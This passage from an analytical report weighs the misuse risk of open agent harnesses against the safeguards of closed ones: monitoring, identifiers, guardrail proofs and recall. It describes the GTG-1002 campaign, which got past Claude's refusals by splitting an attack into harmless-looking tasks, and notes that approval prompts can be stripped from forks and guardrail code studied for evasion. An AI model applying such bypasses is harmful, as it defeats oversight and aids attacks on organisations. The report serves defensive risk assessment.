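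A fork that uses a closed model moves its users from the first situation towards the second. If an agent in a fork tried to delete `exports`, the provider would see the command but might not know whether a person had approved it or whether a sandbox was available to stop it. Still, each request normally includes much of the earlier conversation, so a misuse classifier may have enough context to detect an attack.

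How much the provider can investigate afterwards depends on which records it keeps. Soldani reports that Anthropic normally keeps business and API data for 30 days, and sessions flagged for a policy violation for up to two years. Under agreements with some corporate customers, Anthropic stores nothing after it returns the response, except to comply with the law or deal with misuse. Real-time monitoring doesn't depend on these records, so a provider can still block a request it won't store.

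An attacker can also divide the work among several companies' systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a user could build an agent this way, and that none of the systems would look important enough by itself to monitor closely.

### Identifying agents outside a provider's control

Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to find out where agents operate and who uses them: identifiers attached to an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. These are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent for its users. For agents that people download and run themselves, the researchers looked at who else the agent depends on.

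Checks by cloud providers might survive changes to an agent's code. A deployment of thousands of agents uses enough computing power for a provider to notice, and the provider could ask the customer to prove that identifiers or logs are in place. These checks would miss one person running one agent on a laptop.

The services that agents use could also enforce safeguards. A bank, for example, could refuse requests from any agent without an identifier from a deployer the bank trusts. This works even if the harness and model are both open, because the bank controls its own systems. The main weakness is that an agent could use the bank's website as a person would and never reveal that it is an agent. The bank would then need to tell people from software, or ask for proof of identity before risky transactions.

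Both approaches could cause harm. A few companies supply most of the world's cloud computing, so Chan and colleagues warned that monitoring all their customers would be close to monitoring much of society. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified companies, users could have to choose agents that log far more than necessary. The researchers suggested starting with voluntary standards and limiting identifiers to high-risk services. They also wanted free, open-source tools for adding identifiers, with an independent body to certify them. Their model was Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates.

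The identifiers agents use now are easy to fake. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry records that Anthropic labels Claude's web traffic with names such as "Claude-User", but doesn't publish fixed network addresses that websites could use to verify them. Anyone who edits a harness can delete or copy such a label. Chan and colleagues thought cryptographic methods might be needed to prove which agent sent a request.

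A more recent proposal uses cryptography to prove that a particular safeguard ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider agents that somebody else operates, such as a bot on Telegram. Its users can't tell whether the operator has removed the guardrail, a program that checks the agent's actions or answers. The proof works like this:

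1. The operator runs the agent and a published guardrail in a protected area of a cloud server.
2. The server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the guardrail program, which changes if anyone edits the code.
3. For each response, the hardware signs a statement containing that fingerprint and a second one computed from the request and the response.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the first fingerprint with one computed from the published code.

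In tests on OpenClaw agents, the check detected an edited guardrail in all 10 trials and an altered response in all 100. Running inside the protected area made the guardrails and responses 25 to 38 per cent slower, and the server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

The proof shows only that the guardrail ran, and guardrails make mistakes. One guardrail in the test caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. An operator can also study the public code to find ways around the guardrail, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. But the method lets an operator prove that a published safeguard is in place while keeping the agent's prompts secret. An operator who wants no safeguard can offer no proof, so the method would have most effect if users or online services refused to deal with agents that lacked one.

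### Recalling copies already in use

When someone finds a dangerous flaw in an agent, the developer can release a fix for the official version, but an employer can often act sooner. Claude Code checks for new server-managed settings every hour, so a company could forbid a dangerous command in most sessions already running on its staff's machines. The company can also set a minimum version, but Soldani notes that Claude Code ignores an invalid value for this setting, so a typo would leave old versions in use.

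A fix reaches a fork only if the fork's maintainer has kept the relevant code and adopts the fix. The provider of a closed model can still suspend accounts or withdraw the model, but withdrawing it stops every copy of the agent that depends on it, including safe ones. Refusing only unpatched copies would be better, but the provider would have to identify them from information the client sends, and an edited client can claim to be any version. Identifiers backed by certificates might help, because the issuer could revoke an agent's certificate and services could then refuse that agent.

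Even that option is gone when users run an open model on their own hardware. The companies that host such software may also be unwilling to remove it. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

### Copies with stronger safeguards

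People who modify agents can also make them safer. The best-documented example is SecureClaw, a free add-on for OpenClaw from Adversa AI, the company that reported the flaw in Claude Code's command rules. According to Help Net Security's *SecureClaw*, the add-on runs 55 checks on an installation and can correct some of the problems it finds. It also gives the model 15 rules about how to behave.

Adversa's co-founder, Alex Polyakov, said that most tools competing with the company's SecureClaw consist only of instructions to the model, which an attacker can persuade the model to ignore. SecureClaw enforces part of its protection in code. Adversa also kept the model's rules short, at about 1,150 tokens, because a model can lose track of instructions in a long conversation. These are the seller's own claims, and the article includes no independent test of how many attacks SecureClaw stops.

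Firms can also harden an agent without changing its source code. Google's enterprise guide shows administrators how to keep the agent from operating without approval, allow only a short list of read-only commands, and run every tool in a container the company built. Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw behind a guardrail that doesn't ship with it.

These examples are better evidence for modification in general than for publishing the code. SecureClaw is an add-on, and the rest rely on settings or on software around the agent. Companies can do much the same with a closed agent. For instance, Claude Code lets an administrator run a check after every file edit. Source code becomes necessary when no setting can fix a flaw inside the harness, as with the limit on long command chains in Claude Code. Anyone who fixes such a flaw only in their own copy has to maintain the change through every new release.

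### How many copies are weaker or stronger

Nobody has measured how many deployed agents have weaker or stronger safeguards than the original. Without those numbers, we can't say whether letting people modify agents makes the average copy safer.

Anthropic's study comes closest. It found that 80 per cent of tool calls on its public API came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. But Claude made these judgements from single tool calls, and could have missed safeguards that weren't mentioned in the text. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Most importantly, the study didn't compare any agent with an official version, so an agent that had lost four of its five safeguards would still count as having at least one.

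The number of forks on GitHub doesn't measure how many people use modified versions. A fork may be an unmodified copy that nobody runs, and one modified version could have more users than all the others combined.

An agent's harness sends its system prompt and tool descriptions to the model provider with each request, so providers could compare these with the ones in official releases and estimate how many agents use altered versions. This wouldn't show whether a fork had lost its approval prompts or sandbox. Researchers could check that by comparing the permission and sandbox code in public forks with the original, and could use download figures to estimate how many people each change affects. Neither method would count private forks that run open models, which also have no provider to refuse a request.

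## How much published agent code adds to misuse

Publishing a general-purpose harness probably adds little to misuse, because an attacker can already use other public harnesses or write a small one that does nearly as well on many tasks. This is less clear for long, open-ended jobs, where elaborate harnesses have an advantage, and for agents built specifically to attack computers. No published experiment seems to measure how much a released harness helps an attacker. Counts of known attacks are a poor substitute, because misuse of closed agents is easier to detect.

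### The marginal-risk framework

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing this risk. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyber attacks. An incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show by itself that openness adds risk.

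Their paper is about model weights, but the steps also suit a harness. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a coding agent that normally runs on a closed model:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. Here it is a criminal with some programming experience who wants an agent to break into companies' servers unattended. (The malware lures that followed the Claude Code leak are a different threat, since those criminals needed only the product's name.)
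2. Work out the existing risk. The criminal could already use Codex or OpenCode, a closed agent with its approval prompts turned off, or ordinary tools such as Metasploit, a free program for testing a system's defences.
3. List the existing defences. The model's provider can refuse requests and ban the account, and companies can install security updates and monitor their networks.
4. Estimate the added risk, meaning whatever the new harness would let the criminal do that the existing options would not.
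5. Consider how easily people could defend against it. Companies could run the same harness to test their own servers, and the provider could adjust its classifiers, but nobody could recall the code.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the criminal will keep needing a closed model.

How much published agent code adds to misuse depends heavily on what attackers could already use. The first public harness may have helped them a good deal, but a later one adds only its improvement over the best one already available. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, so the comparison has to include the ways around a closed product's safeguards.

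"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its risk framework to automated searches for software flaws and concluded that open weights added little risk. It reported no known evidence, as of early 2024, that malicious users had successfully used open models for this. Its conclusion assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models can now write working exploits within hours of a patch's release, so the 2024 estimate is out of date, though the method may still be useful.

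The framework also leaves out the benefits of openness and any risk that nobody has thought of yet. Marginal risk alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to publish.

### An attacker with and without the code

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the criminal has 50 days and a model that can attack 20 servers a day. With the new published harness, they spend two days removing the approval prompts and connecting the model, then break into 5 per cent of the servers they attack. Writing their own harness takes seven days, and because it is cruder, they break into only 4 per cent. An older public harness is nearly as good as the new one.

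| Criminal's choice | Days of preparation | Servers attacked | Success rate | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New published harness | 2 | 960 | 5% | 48 |
| Homemade harness | 7 | 860 | 4% | 34 |
| Older public harness | 2 | 960 | 4.8% | 46 |

Using the new harness instead of writing one adds 14 break-ins, an increase of about 40 per cent. Only five of these come from the five days saved, because a homemade harness of equal quality would have produced 43 break-ins. The other nine come from the new harness's higher quality.

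Over 250 days, the time saved would still add only five break-ins, but the difference in quality would add about 49. For a persistent attacker, then, how well a homemade harness works matters much more than how long it takes to write.

But without the new release, an attacker would usually use the older public harness, so the release adds only two break-ins in the 50 days. This is true even for a criminal who can't write a harness. They would gain all 48 break-ins only if no other harness were available and no AI model would write one for them.

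### How close a small harness comes

A basic harness is easy to write. Barbaste and colleagues include a 90-line starter version in their study of eleven agents. The small research harness mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. A criminal who wants an agent to work unattended doesn't need permission checks, but could find the error recovery in commercial products useful.

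*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with two commercial harnesses on 53 programming tasks based on recent changes to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The agents could not look up the real solutions online, and hidden tests checked their work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75.5 per cent of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 73.6 per cent with Codex. Claude Opus 5 also solved 75.5 per cent with mini-SWE-agent, but 69.8 per cent with Claude Code.

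Each pairing of model and harness made 159 attempts, so mini-SWE-agent led by three successes in one case and nine in the other. These leads are too small to show that it is better, but they suggest that the commercial harnesses probably don't have a large advantage on this kind of task.

Results on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of real software bugs, suggest that the gap has narrowed as models have improved. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists scores for the same models in different harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 per cent of the problems with mini-SWE-agent and 63.7 per cent with its developer's own harness. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, solved 74.2 and 76.2 per cent respectively.

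However, SWE-bench Verified is no longer a reliable test. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, partly because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and partly because some of the tests reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. A model that can reproduce a bug's solution from its training data needs little help from its harness, so these scores may make small harnesses look better than they are.

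*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the same trend. It tested ten open-weight models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of bugs. OpenCode's lead was about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max, but only 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max and 0.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The pattern was less regular among the older DeepSeek models, the weakest of which gained little from OpenCode's elaborate harness.

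### Where the harness makes a large difference

Hu and colleagues found that elaborate harnesses gave strong models a clear advantage on a harder kind of task. In ProgramBench, an agent has to recreate a whole program from scratch, which often takes tens of thousands of lines of code. The researchers also built NanoHarness by adding five parts to mini-SWE-agent, including better file tools and helper agents for particular jobs.

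| Harness | Score with Qwen3.7-Max | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

An attack on a company's network is probably more like ProgramBench than like fixing one bug, because the agent has to explore an unfamiliar system and keep track of its progress over many steps. If so, a good harness would help an attacker more than it helped in the bug-fixing tests.

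But NanoHarness recovered roughly four-fifths of Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent. A skilled programmer who knows which parts matter can therefore get most of the benefit without copying a commercial product. Hu and colleagues based those parts on commercial designs, including Claude Code and Codex, so publishing a harness may also help attackers who never run it.

Software can also do some of this work. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system that started with a harness containing only a command line and revised it repeatedly until the harness solved 71.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The improved harness also worked with other families of models. But more features don't always help. When Hu and colleagues added only a feature that compresses long sessions, ProgramBench scores fell by 4 to 5 points.

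*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) is further evidence that the choice of harness matters. It compared seven general-purpose harnesses using three models, with the same coding tasks and limits. Success and cost varied substantially between harnesses even when the model was the same.

The largest recent gap between two harnesses running the same model comes from the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score in September 2026 was 62.7 per cent with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. The higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower about $26,000. When the model used little reasoning, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

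The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also makes the model's hidden reasoning available in later requests, and it condenses long conversations instead of dropping their oldest parts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because without its past reasoning the model had to work out the game again after every move.

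Both features are settings in OpenAI's public API, so someone who writes their own harness can turn them on without copying Codex. The 37-point gap therefore shows that harness design can matter a lot, but not that a published harness gives an attacker a 37-point advantage. OpenAI can also cut off a user's access to these features by banning their account. An attacker who runs an open model would need another way to preserve the model's reasoning.

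In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) modified an agent in a setting closer to real misuse. They raised its success on hacking-competition puzzles by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting score, using less than $36 of computing and no help from a stronger model. Some of the changes were to the harness, and others were to the model or the amount of computing used on each puzzle. The puzzles were written for secondary-school students and the model is old by 2026 standards, so the figure may not apply to current agents.

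Given Wei and colleagues' result, a developer who tests only the version it plans to release will underestimate what attackers could do with it. But attackers can improve a homemade harness just as cheaply, so a published one gives them less of a head start. The gains were larger when the agent could retry from the same starting point. Companies can deny attackers some of this benefit, for example by locking an account after several failed logins.

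### A closed agent and an open one in real attacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese government sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers got past the model's refusals by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also built their own attack framework around Claude Code, about six months before the tool's source code leaked in 2026.

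The product's code was closed, but anyone with an account could use it, including the group. Anthropic could link the activity together, ban the accounts and warn the affected organisations because it controlled the service. It could still have banned the accounts if the group had used the same model through a fork of an open harness.

The clearest case involving an open agent is a campaign in early 2026 that compromised hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, which companies use to protect their networks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the suspected Russian-speaking attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source agent for testing security. The security company Team Cymru linked the tool to the campaign by examining an internet address the attacker used to scan for vulnerable firewalls.

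SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* adds that the tool ran on 21 IP addresses between 20 January and 26 February, and one of them had communicated with breached firewalls. This is good evidence that the attacker had CyberStrikeAI, but weaker evidence of how many break-ins depended on it, and it can't show whether the attacker would have failed without the tool. Some of the other 20 addresses may have belonged to people testing their own systems.

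| | GTG-1002 | FortiGate campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code, closed and general-purpose | CyberStrikeAI, open and built for security testing |
| How attackers got access | An account with Anthropic | A public download |
| How others detected the agent | Anthropic saw activity on its own service | Team Cymru traced an internet address |
| What others could do | Ban accounts and warn targets | Secure firewalls and block addresses, but not withdraw the tool |

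If CyberStrikeAI was using a closed model, that model's provider could also have cut it off. The two campaigns had different attackers, targets and tools, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from openness.

Known cases undercount misuse of open agents because no company sees all of it. Anthropic looks for misuse of its models and publishes some of what it finds. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 of Anthropic's labels for threat groups in its entry for the company's September 2026 misuse report. Nobody can compile a similar list for agents that run entirely on attackers' machines. Attacks with those agents become known only if a victim or a security company notices them and identifies the software the attacker used.

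Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed agents and 100 with open agents on their own hardware. If a provider detects 40 of the attacks with closed agents, and investigators identify the agent in five of the others, the public record will show eight times as many attacks with closed agents. The record could also mislead people about trends. If attackers move to local models after a ban, reported misuse may fall while actual misuse stays the same.

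### Agents built for attack

The argument that attackers can easily rebuild a harness is weaker for agents like CyberStrikeAI. A general-purpose harness contains a loop, some tools and a way of managing long sessions, but little about how to carry out an attack. CyberStrikeAI comes with more than 100 security tools, predefined roles and specialised testing skills, none of which are in a 90-line harness.

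In Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*, the company's David Shipley calls it "irresponsible" to make such a sophisticated tool public. His concern is reasonable, but the added risk depends on what attackers could already do. They already had Metasploit and many other tools, so an agent's main contribution may be to choose among them and use them in a sensible order. That might save an expert a few days, but a novice might not manage it at all without the agent. As models improve, they may be able to do more of this without the agent's code, which would make the knowledge built into that code less valuable.

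Defenders can also use these agents, because testing a network properly involves many of the same actions as attacking it. But the case for structured access is stronger for attack agents than for coding agents, because fewer people need them and limiting access to verified security professionals would inconvenience fewer legitimate users. Restricting an attack agent would achieve less if it were similar to one that is already public, such as CyberStrikeAI.

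### What would settle the question

A controlled experiment could measure how much a published harness helps. Researchers would build an isolated copy of a company's network and give every participant the same model, budget and time. They would then assign participants at random to one of three groups:

- people who can write their own harness with AI help or use any harness that is already public
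- people who can also use the new general-purpose harness
- people who can also use an agent built for attack

All participants should be free to modify what they receive, as real attackers would be. The researchers would record how often each group reached its target, how long it took and what it cost. They would need both novices and experts, because an average could hide a large benefit to novices. A parallel experiment could give the same software to defenders and measure how many more flaws they found and fixed.

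The researchers could also run the finished harnesses automatically, which would be much cheaper than recruiting more people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 4 and 5 per cent in the earlier example, they would need about 6,700 attempts with each harness. They would need only about 390 to detect a difference between 50 and 60 per cent, so it would make sense to choose tasks that agents complete roughly half the time. The tests should cover both a closed model and an open one on local hardware, since a closed model's refusals could hide what the harness adds.

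An experiment couldn't show how many criminals would use the new harness. Investigators could help by recording which harness and model the attacker used in each incident, and whether the attacker had modified them. Model providers could compare how often a harness's standard prompts appear in the misuse they detect, before and after its source becomes public. They could try this with Grok Build, whose code has been released.
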